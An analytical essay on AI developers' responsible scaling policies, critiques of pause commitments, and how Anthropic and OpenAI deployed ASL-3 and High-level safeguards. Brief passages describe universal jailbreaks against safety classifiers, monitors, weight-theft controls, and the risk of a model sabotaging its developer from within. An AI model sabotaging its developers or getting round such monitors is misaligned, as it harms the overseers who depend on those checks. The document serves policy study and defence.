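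A bigger problem is that the company judging whether a model has reached a threshold has a stake in the answer. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. The higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. His account gives critics fairly strong evidence that this pressure existed, because he had worked on the policy and still believed in the general approach, but it leaves open whether the pressure changed any result.

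A policy can reduce the problem by requiring the company to act when the evidence is unclear. One critic complained in 2023 that developers could keep scaling until someone showed that a model was dangerous, and said other high-risk industries work the opposite way. A defender answered that Anthropic already carried a burden, because it had to run tests and argue from the results that a model was not dangerous. Precautionary activation later increased that burden by leaving Anthropic with much less to gain from unclear evidence, though its own staff still decide whether they have ruled out a threshold.

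The company can also rewrite the policy. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic described its framework as one that "will evolve over time". Habryka returned to the argument in 2026 and wrote that the only condition that had really mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they did not. Hubinger objected that in 2023 he had been defending the clarity of the text and had never claimed that it could not change. The distinction is fair, but in drawing it he concedes most of what the critics wanted to show. A clear clause still has some value even if the company can amend it, because outsiders can see what the company has given up. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's pause commitment increased the damage its reputation would suffer if it released a model without adequate safeguards.

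The second and third premises also reinforce each other. A company does not have to halt if it can prepare its safeguards in time, and if it can't, it may be able to change what counts as adequate. Habryka later said he had consistently predicted such a change for ASL-4. He considered security against state hackers unachievable and expected Anthropic to change the standard before it had to meet it.

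### A worked example

A small calculation, which is only an illustration, makes these possibilities easier to compare. Let c be the month in which a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, and s the month in which the required safeguards are ready. If the developer follows its policy, the length of the halt in months is

max(0, s − c).

In words, the developer waits from the declaration until the safeguards are ready, and does not wait at all if they were ready first.

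Suppose the developer declares the crossing in month 10. If the safeguards are ready in month 8, there is no halt. If they are not ready until month 14, the halt lasts four months.

Suppose the company expects the four-month halt and wants to avoid it. One of the required safeguards takes its engineers five months. If the company drops that requirement, the other safeguards are ready in month 9 and there is no halt. It can also avoid the halt by keeping every requirement and declaring the crossing in month 15, perhaps after ordering another round of tests, because the safeguards will have been ready for a month by then.

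Either change removes the same four months, but the risks differ. A company that drops the requirement works with weaker protection from month 10 for as long as the new standard lasts. A company that delays the declaration has full protection in month 14, but first spends four months training or using a model that has already crossed the threshold, without the safeguards it considers necessary. Outsiders can often detect a dropped requirement by comparing two versions of the policy, but they will rarely detect a late declaration because they would have to know when the model crossed the threshold.

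There can be good reasons for either change. The five-month safeguard may have turned out to be useless, or the first test may have been a false alarm. Caution can also make a halt longer. If the company cannot rule out in month 8 that the model has crossed the threshold, and treats it as if it has, it has to wait six months for safeguards that arrive in month 14.

By the same arithmetic, halting becomes routine if safeguards consistently take longer to build than the scaling between thresholds. Suppose a developer always needs 12 months to scale from one threshold to the next, and starts building the next safeguards when the scaling begins. If the safeguards take 10 months, the developer never halts. If they take 18 months, it halts for six months out of every 18. If they take three years, it halts for two years out of every three. Faster AI progress shortens the 12 months and so lengthens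 the halts, unless the time needed to build safeguards shrinks by as much.

### Four possible outcomes

A developer approaching a threshold therefore faces four possible outcomes. It may have its safeguards ready in time, or hold back until they are. It may weaken the standard by removing a safeguard or accepting less protection. Or it may restate the threshold, which here includes redefining it, replacing the tests and postponing the declaration. A company could also break its policy, but it has little reason to if it can amend the policy first.

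| Outcome | In the example | Does it support the critics? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready in time | s = 8, c = 10; no halt | Only if the company chose easy safeguards so as to be ready |
| Hold | s = 14, c = 10; four months | No, if the safety level caused it |
| Weakened standard | s moves from 14 to 9; no halt | Yes, if the company did it to avoid the halt |
| Restated threshold | c moves from 10 to 15; no halt | Yes, if the company did it to avoid the halt |

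Safeguards that are ready in time are consistent with both accounts, for the same reasons that an unused pause clause is. To tell which account is right, one has to examine the safeguards themselves, particularly whether they stop the attacks they are meant to stop.

A single hold caused by a safety level would refute the claim that a ladder cannot halt anyone, but it would not show that developers will halt whenever they should, especially if the hold was short and inexpensive. A company might accept a month's delay to a product and still refuse to stop training for three years.

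A weakened standard or a restated threshold would be the best evidence for the critics, but the reason for the change matters. If a company removes a required safeguard soon after learning that it will miss the deadline, for a reason that applied just as well when it wrote the requirement, the deadline is the most likely explanation. If it substitutes an equally strong safeguard, or if independent experts had already called the old one pointless, the change is weak evidence.

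The argument also implies that outcomes should vary by rung. On the lower rungs, where safeguards are expensive but feasible, developers should mostly have them ready in time. Weakened standards and restated thresholds should become more common on the higher rungs, where safeguards may take years or need new science. If the critics are wrong, the long holds should appear on those higher rungs.

### The comparison with biosafety levels

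Anthropic loosely based its levels on those of laboratory biosafety, which have been in use for decades. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish a manual that describes four levels, each with prescribed working practices, equipment and building design. At the highest level, scientists handle agents such as the Ebola virus in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The levels set out how to contain an agent but do not themselves forbid experiments, and there is no fifth level at which scientists have to stop.

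Prohibitions come from outside the ladder. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the smallpox virus, so another laboratory cannot qualify by building better containment. The World Health Organization oversees the two laboratories' research on the virus.

The United States also halted some research for a time without using the biosafety levels to decide. The gain-of-function experiments at issue make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading, usually to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily, and it started a review of the risks and benefits. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and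 Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals one by one. Reviewers had to consider whether the potential benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

A laboratory could not escape the pause by showing that it met its biosafety level, because officials were asking whether the experiments should take place at all, not how to contain them. The episode shows that a ladder of containment levels can coexist with a halt if someone outside the laboratory has the power to impose one. It does not show whether the levels made the halt more or less likely, since there was no similar field without levels to compare. The halt was also temporary, and the government resumed funding once it had a way to review proposals.

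The third premise also fits laboratories less well than AI companies, because government agencies rather than the laboratories write the biosafety levels. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it will handle, so it can prepare the right facility before the work begins. An AI developer may discover during training that its model needs stronger protection, which is why its policy needs a pause clause. In 2014, officials could halt experiments by withholding grants. The leading AI companies pay for training with money from investors and customers, so a government would need legal power over the training itself to halt it.

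## Does offering a way to continue weaken the case for stopping?

Some critics argue that when developers and their allies publish a respectable way to continue, they make it harder to persuade anyone to stop. A politician who has to choose between a moratorium and a reasonable-sounding alternative will probably take the alternative. Unlike the earlier objections, which concern how pause clauses work, this one would apply even if every clause were sound and every company honoured it.

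People argued over this most intensely in the last week of October 2023, just before the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government had asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "responsible capability scaling" first. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, presented this as a new framework for managing risk. The government had taken up the idea, and most of the name, about a month after METR published its proposal.

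### The charge of October 2023

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Connor Leahy and Gabe, 2023) made the accusation harshly. Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture and campaigned to halt progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He and Gabe had discussed pauses and moratoriums with politicians, investors, business contacts and AI safety researchers. People often told them that they were in a minority and that most of the AI safety community did not want to stop. They also heard that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling, and if so, taking it was easier than stopping.

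Leahy and Gabe wrote that many safety researchers privately believed all progress towards AGI would stop in a saner world, but were much more vocal in their support for scaling policies. They called this lying, even if nobody had stated anything false. Separately, they accused Amodei and METR of saying things that companies racing to build AGI could quote against anyone who wanted to stop. They wrote that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to frame a moratorium as an extreme position, and that METR had described scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

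Readers mostly criticized the first accusation. One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they hide their preference for $20. Another doubted that most people at the companies and funders in question held the belief Leahy and Gabe attributed to them.

According to the post, its targets could easily prove it wrong by saying publicly that they would prefer a stop. Two of the main promoters of scaling policies came close to doing so that same week. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023) wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause now if it were up to him. These statements suggest that Leahy and Gabe had guessed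 correctly what some advocates thought, but they also make it hard to accuse Christiano and Karnofsky of hiding it.

The accusation about effects does not depend on anyone lying, because an honest advocate of a second-best policy can still draw support away from the best one. Two days after the post appeared, METR changed "pragmatic middle ground" to "broad appeal" in its text. The revised text also states that METR does not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

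Other opponents tried to keep governments from endorsing the policies at all. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, Control AI, a campaign group founded that month, takes credit for a summit communiqué that did not endorse scaling policies and for the British prime minister's refusal to use the term when asked. Whatever the campaign's part in this, the result did not last long. At Seoul in May 2024, governments that had avoided the word "scaling" welcomed commitments with the same basic structure.

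### Who has to give a reason

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AGI, objected that under scaling policies developers scale up by default and stop only under certain conditions. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he wrote that even the most conscientious developers leave those conditions vague. He would have been much less worried if developers had promised not to scale unless they really needed to, and had listed the signs of such a need.

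A company could run the same tests whether its default is to keep scaling or to wait. The default determines what it does when the results are unclear or when nobody thought to test for a particular danger.

One of Christiano's readers objected that solving all the known problems is not enough for safety, because there may be dangers nobody has foreseen. Christiano agreed that this was a valid concern, but replied that critics cannot move the burden of proof "by fiat", and that someone has to convince companies or governments first. He thought specific policies helped with this, because people can argue about whether a particular test would give warning early enough, while a vague promise to be safe gives them little to examine. This is a fair point about persuasion, but it leaves Soares's objection largely unanswered, because a company that wanted to reverse the default could do so in its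 own policy without convincing anyone else.

Soares said it was good that companies had begun to note conditions under which they would pause, and he saw this as a first step towards not advancing at all. He thought the main value of testing models was that it might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. If he is right about that, the tests that scaling policies require could strengthen the case for stopping, even if the policies themselves weaken it.

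Soares also asked what would happen if the leading companies' tests indicated danger and the companies announced that they could not proceed safely, while small research groups were not far behind. A company's policy cannot solve this problem, because it binds only that company. Soares wanted governments to have a plan ready. He also wanted controls on advanced chips, and independent panels to estimate how much risk each company was creating.

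### Campos on risk without a stated limit

Simeon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, made a more technical criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), written under the name simeon_c. He compared the policies with risk management in other dangerous industries. In a standard procedure, an organisation first states how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, and makes changes until the estimates fall below the limit. Afterwards it keeps monitoring and reports to the people who bear the risk.

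Nuclear regulators in the United States require reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. An engineer can then judge whether a proposed cooling system is good enough by comparing the design's expected frequency with that limit.

Campos complained that scaling policies describe a dangerous ability and prescribe safeguards for it without first stating what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable once those safeguards are in place. RSP 1.0 described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that it matters enormously whether this means one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic could show the risk was below one in a thousand. Anthropic had also written down its ASL-3 protections while it was still working out how large the biological risks were, and he asked whether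 any result of that work could make the company stop for two years.

His argument is easier to see with numbers, which here are invented. Let r be the yearly probability that a model causes a catastrophe without safeguards, e the share of that risk that safeguards remove, and t the highest yearly probability that people are willing to accept. Going on is acceptable only if

r × (1 − e) ≤ t.

Suppose the yearly risk r is 2% and the safeguards remove 90% of it. The remaining risk is 0.2% a year, or about 2% over ten years. The company may continue if people will accept a risk of 1% a year, but not if they will accept only 0.1%. A policy that only lists safeguards would let the company continue in either case once it has met its level, so meeting the level doesn't show that continuing is safe.

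Campos reported that forecasters and researchers he had asked put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system several times above 1%, and as high as 5%. These figures deserve little weight because he did not say how many people he asked, and in 2023 they were estimating the effects of models that did not yet exist. His argument doesn't depend on the figures, since it concerns the absence of any limit, not the size of the risk.

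A serious practical objection is that nobody can calculate r. A reactor has pumps and valves with known failure rates, whereas researchers do not understand how AI models produce their answers. Campos answered that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had to estimate rare accidents from very little data, and that they improved with repetition. This is a better reason to require estimates than to trust the first ones. A company could at least state its limit without knowing how to measure against it, which would show outsiders what it was trying to achieve. OpenAI's first framework partly did this two months later by setting a ceiling on the remaining risk, though it attached no probability to its ratings.

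Campos also saw a political danger, because two versions of a policy can look alike to a legislator if they differ only in technical details and neither gives a figure for the remaining risk. He expected companies to promote the weaker version by arguing that a pause was unrealistic and bad for innovation. Legislators would then probably adopt it because it seemed to offer both faster progress and safety. He was sceptical of the reply that voluntary policies would become stricter with time. He asked for an example of an industry that had managed this within five years, and wrote that in aviation it took decades and many crashes.

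He proposed several changes:

- Companies should call the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", a name that does not assume scaling will continue or imply that the measures are sufficient.
- Each policy should open with a statement that its measures are voluntary steps taken under competitive pressure, that the company cannot show they are enough, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy.
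- Each should also refer readers to a separate document listing the measures that would be enough, which regulation should then require.
- An independent body should choose a group of forecasters and experts in AI and risk management to estimate the dangers of an ASL-3 system. They would estimate, for instance, how likely particular states are to steal it in a given year and what might follow a theft.

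He suggested that companies could also promise to adopt the sufficient measures if all their large competitors did the same under reliable enforcement. A company could make that promise without falling behind, because it would take effect only when its large competitors were bound too.

Even some defenders partly agreed with the complaint about the name. Christiano wrote that it was reasonable to object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible", and that the name might not be right. One of his readers was more troubled by the word "scaling", which suggests that scaling will continue whatever the tests show. Other companies soon chose different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but kept the same structure. A better name alone would therefore not have answered Campos's objection.

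### Christiano's defence

Christiano, who had supplied much of the thinking behind METR's proposal, agreed with the critics on much, including that developers were not ready for very powerful AI and that voluntary action was not enough. He thought development would need to pause at some point if protections did not improve. But he considered the risk in 2023 low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting danger and responding to it.

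He argued that even a preliminary policy, such as Anthropic's, reduced risk. Like other defenders, he thought it gave the company a reason to hurry with its safeguards. He also thought the written commitment made a pause more likely if the safeguards were late. He put the probability that the ASL-3 tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". Campos would presumably have asked whether anyone had agreed to accept the remaining risk.

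Christiano responded to the political charge by arguing that scaling policies make effective regulation more likely. They show legislators what companies already do and help establish that serious precautions can be necessary. They also give outsiders something specific to criticise, so a journalist or legislator can point to a weak clause and demand a better one. He said he would have significant reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder. He had mostly recommended them where the likely alternative was less action.

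His disagreement with Leahy probably depends mainly on this last condition. If a legislator would otherwise do nothing, a scaling policy can only help, but it may give one who was seriously considering a moratorium a reason to drop it. Both situations can occur, even in the same country a year apart. Hubinger, who had welcomed people asking for stronger measures, told Campos that he expected chances to regulate to keep arising as AI became more important economically. On that view, an early and inadequate law does little harm because legislators can revise it later. Campos thought there was too little time for that before the risks grew.

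Christiano's boldest claim was that a very good scaling policy, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. One reader found this implausible and guessed that even a strong international treaty would only lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, with export controls for countries that refused to join. He also assumed that developers would pause for much longer if it proved extremely hard to make AI systems do what people intend. The tenfold figure therefore assumes that governments enforce something like a scaling policy almost everywhere. Applying it to companies' voluntary policies would be the mistake that the critics feared.

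### Karnofsky on partial pauses

The worldwide pause that Karnofsky favoured would have covered larger models, better algorithms and the production of advanced chips. He worried that a campaign for this might win something much weaker. Some countries might pause while others did not, and researchers would move to the countries that had not paused. Governments might ban large training runs but allow companies to keep improving their algorithms and accumulating hardware. When such a ban ended, or when someone found a way round it, AI could advance much faster than it would have without a pause, and with a more intense race between countries. A badly enforced ban would also depend largely on companies' honesty, so it would hold back the careful ones most.

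Christiano had a similar concern about a pause in Western countries that did not restrict chip production. One of his readers replied that the evidence for a sudden catch-up was poor, because a pause in training would also reduce investment in chips.

However, Karnofsky did not oppose every partial pause. He thought it would probably be good for the United States to pass a law against training runs larger than those of the most advanced models of the time, if the public broadly supported it. He held this view even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined, because the law would signal internationally how serious the danger was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and it did nothing about hardware or algorithms. He had little confidence in either judgement. His two examples differ mainly in whether the pause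 has enough political support to last, and campaigners would say they are trying to build that support.

Karnofsky preferred scaling policies partly because he thought, as Hubinger did, that people who doubted the dangers could accept them too. He stressed that people could agree to one condition for pausing without agreeing that it was the only one. Critics replied that the policies were a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky, since those who wanted an immediate stop had rejected them.

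He acknowledged the danger Leahy and Gabe described, that governments might treat scaling policies as sufficient and decline to regulate, or might simply write them into law. He thought the danger was small. If there were strong political support for stricter rules, he expected governments to treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If there were not, he thought it would be a major gain for the industry's standards to include conditional pauses at all. But this assumes that political support exists independently of the policies, while the critics claim that the policies reduce it.

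### What evidence could decide between them?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the critics' mechanism outside AI, in experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek strict regulation when companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The AI industry may be close to that, since METR counted twelve developers with published policies.

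Later work found weaker or opposite effects. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that announcements of changes in corporate practice can increase public support for laws requiring the same practice, depending on people's politics. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reported two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Telling people about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on their support for bottle-deposit laws. Telling them about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100.

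The small total effect in the Walmart experiment seems to have combined two opposing effects. Participants who read about the company's efforts thought it less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for a law. But they also tended to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support. These are roughly the mechanisms Christiano and his critics had in mind. When Kim and colleagues repeated part of the 2018 study, they found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who had passed a check on the information they were given.

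The evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that scaling policies will turn the public against regulation. It is less reassuring about politicians, whom Leahy and Gabe were also trying to persuade, because Kim and colleagues studied members of the public and their results do not overturn the earlier finding about officials. Supporting a bottle deposit is also different from supporting a halt to an entire technology.

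Surveys of attitudes to AI don't supply the missing evidence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents across seven countries preferred, on average, government to private authority over AI, though Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology companies. The survey did not measure whether learning about a company's safety policy changes people's views. A more useful study would give one group of officials a description of a scaling policy, a second group the same description with a statement that the policy's authors would prefer a global pause, and a third group neither. It would then ask all of them whether they supported a law that could halt training.

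Legislation offers a more direct test, and in the United States it has adopted a duty to publish a framework but not a duty to halt. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework. The California Legislature's analysis calls it much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed, and describes its approach as very light-touch. A developer that puts a pause clause in its framework has to implement it, but the law sets no level of risk at which developers must stop. New York's RAISE Act originally went further. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, until amendments removed that ban and a requirement for yearly independent audits.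 Davis Polk reports that the governor had made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the act closer to California's, including its requirement to publish a framework. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes nearest to a duty to halt. Developers that sign it promise to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to add safeguards or, if necessary, keep the model off the market. But signing is voluntary, and companies decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, so the code contains a conditional pause rather than a stop rule.

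Both sides can cite these laws as support. Christiano expected companies' policies to prepare the way for regulation, and legislators did turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Campos feared that governments would adopt the industry's approach without the limits on risk that he considered essential, and the two American laws roughly fit that description. To decide between them, we would need to know what legislators would have passed if no company had published a framework.

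New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky deployments well after the first scaling policies appeared, so those policies had not made such a ban unthinkable. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' charge. The negotiations that removed the ban could be more revealing. If companies or the governor's staff argued that developers' existing frameworks made it unnecessary, that would be good evidence for the critics. If they mainly argued about cost, competition or consistency with California, the frameworks probably made less difference.

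## What did developers do when a model reached a level that called for stronger safeguards?

They added the safeguards and released the model. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI first treated a release as having High capability in biology in July 2025, and in cybersecurity in February 2026. Neither company announced that it had delayed any of these releases or paused training, and both released stronger models within months. In all three cases, the company added the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its model had crossed the threshold.

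| Launch | Evidence about the threshold | Main safeguards added | Change to the standard beforehand | Announced delay | Did training go on? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May 2025 | Clear gains on weapons-related tests | Filters on questions and answers; more than 100 security controls | Fewer insiders covered from eight days before launch | None | Yes | Safeguards ready in time, but one part of the standard weakened |
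| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI), July 2025 | Small gains over models already close to High | Two-stage monitoring of all traffic; account bans | Framework rewritten that April | None | Yes | Safeguards ready in time, though OpenAI may have declared the crossing late |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), February 2026 | Passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests | Monitoring of hacking requests; identity checks for heavy users | Narrower reading of one requirement, published on launch day | None | Yes | Misuse safeguards in place; dispute over whether OpenAI skipped others |

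### Anthropic's move to ASL-3

Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 safeguards well before it had a model that might need them. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for the filters and security controls, and wrote that many of the security controls were already in place.

Anthropic's next major model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the bioweapon threshold to be released under ASL-2, but it showed some improvement on tests that stand in for steps in making a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply the stronger protections to the next model to become its most advanced, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they were required, and it expected to need practice running them.

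The model that called for stronger safeguards was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic announced the new protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Experts who tried to misuse it also found its behaviour more worrying, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any other model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved much less, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

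Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It was still evaluating the model at launch, and might have returned it to ASL-2 if the results had allowed. Before launch, Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4, and it reported that it had.

Anthropic explained that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. A company that insisted on a clear answer about the model's danger before release might therefore have held Opus 4 back for months. Anthropic instead upgraded its safeguards as a precaution and launched the model while that question was still open, as the critics had predicted.

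### The filters

Anthropic's main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous material in real time. Staff sorted possible uses into three groups: prohibited uses, acceptable uses that might also help someone build a weapon, and plainly harmless ones. They then generated artificial questions and answers for each group and trained the classifiers to tell the groups apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

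The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably defeat its safeguards. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that an attacker would need repeated help with difficult steps over a long period. A universal jailbreak could provide that help throughout the process, while a single leaked fact would be of little use.

Other layers catch what the classifiers miss. Slower programs search past conversations for harm, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. When someone finds one, the company can use a model to write many similar attacks, then train a classifier on them. It expects this to take days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

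Before the launch, testers attacked the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had found remedies for them. It expected people to discover more, and wrote that its first version would almost certainly be imperfect.

### Security and its cost

Anthropic also introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs the model's weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires. Company devices block unapproved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra review.

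The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In a made-up example with one terabyte of weights and a limit of ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy the weights out, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary and expected to tighten it.

The burden Anthropic reported was modest. The classifiers added "moderate" computing costs and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Security and closely related work occupied 5.2% of employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the company had forecast. Anthropic gave no total in money, but wrote in February 2026 that it had managed to introduce the safeguards on its own at reasonable cost to its operations. A well-funded company could therefore finish the work without stopping anything else, as both sides expected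 for the lower levels.

### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic reduced the range of people its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, expert employees under a government's control. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. An insider counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

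An engineer might be able to request two hours on those systems to fix a fault. The old wording required Anthropic's security to protect the weights from her unless she was a highly sophisticated agent of a state. The new wording removed that requirement, even if she was acting alone. ASL-3 still required Anthropic to protect the weights from employees who could not get such access.

Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. In the policy's changelog, it argued that the bioweapon threshold concerns large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the weights do not change the risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic argued that the main danger was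 a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on anyone stealing it.

Critics thought Anthropic had weakened the ASL-3 security standard at the last minute in order to meet it. They could not tell how many employees the new exclusion covered, but suspected it might include a large share of the technical staff. They also pointed out that criminal gangs, which ASL-3 still has to keep out, often break in by taking over an employee's account. Security that cannot stop an employee may also fail to stop a gang using that employee's account. The rule requiring a second person's approval reduces this problem, because one hijacked account is less likely to be enough.

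Critics also disputed the argument about risk, saying that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread to people who wanted weapons. One critic found the weaker standard defensible for the biological threshold but not for the AI research threshold, because a careless or hostile group could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

The amendment also led critics to ask whether Anthropic had been complying with the old version, which nobody outside the company could check. They argued that if its security already met the old requirement, Anthropic had little reason to change it. They acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that satisfied the old rule but were too expensive to keep.

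The timing of the change and the reasoning behind it both count against Anthropic. The reasoning applied just as well in October 2024, when Anthropic last clarified whom ASL-3 security had to stop. On launch day, Anthropic also listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the measures it would continue to improve. It most likely changed the wording because it could not confidently show that it met the old version. However, the policy allowed interim measures, so the old wording might not have delayed Opus 4. Anthropic weakened one part of the standard but finished most of the safeguards in time.

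### Earlier changes to the ladder

Two earlier revisions had also made a halt less likely. Under RSP 1.0, a model that passed the warning tests for autonomous behaviour would have needed ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that these abilities required ASL-3. The change is not evidence that any model was about to cross the threshold.

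In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed a model at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups, and instead promised to review all its thresholds at each upgrade. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out still did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

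The 2023 rule would have required Anthropic to write the definition before training further. It was one of the few clauses that could have stopped training at this point even with the ASL-3 protections complete, and Anthropic removed it less than eight weeks before the launch.

### Anthropic's later models

Anthropic kept ASL-3 and then trained more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These came close to the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. At that threshold, the 2025 policy required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it found the possibility increasingly hard to rule out and thought its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published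 a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

This precaution also did not interrupt development. It took much less work than the move to ASL-3, because the main addition was a document.

By July 2026, Anthropic planned to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds, it planned protections at least as strong, covering a wider range of uses. It recommended a more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which developers should be able to show that even well-resourced attackers were unlikely to jailbreak or steal such models.

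### OpenAI's High level in biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI treated the launch as High, although it wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI considered its previous models to be on the verge of the High level, and reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to it. On 350 questions about virology experiments, ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than earlier models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also gave it ten very difficult questions that required searching scientific literature. It answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3, a model released that April. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3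 usually got wrong, so this comparison probably exaggerates the general difference between the two models.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and added a two-stage monitor that checks all of the model's traffic. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught about 84% of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with weapons, and may report extreme cases to the police.

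Before release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI also recruited people without a biology background to answer questions about producing two dangerous biological agents, with or without ChatGPT Agent. Average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the result makes a dramatic failure of the safeguards less likely but is little evidence about whether the product gave moderate help.

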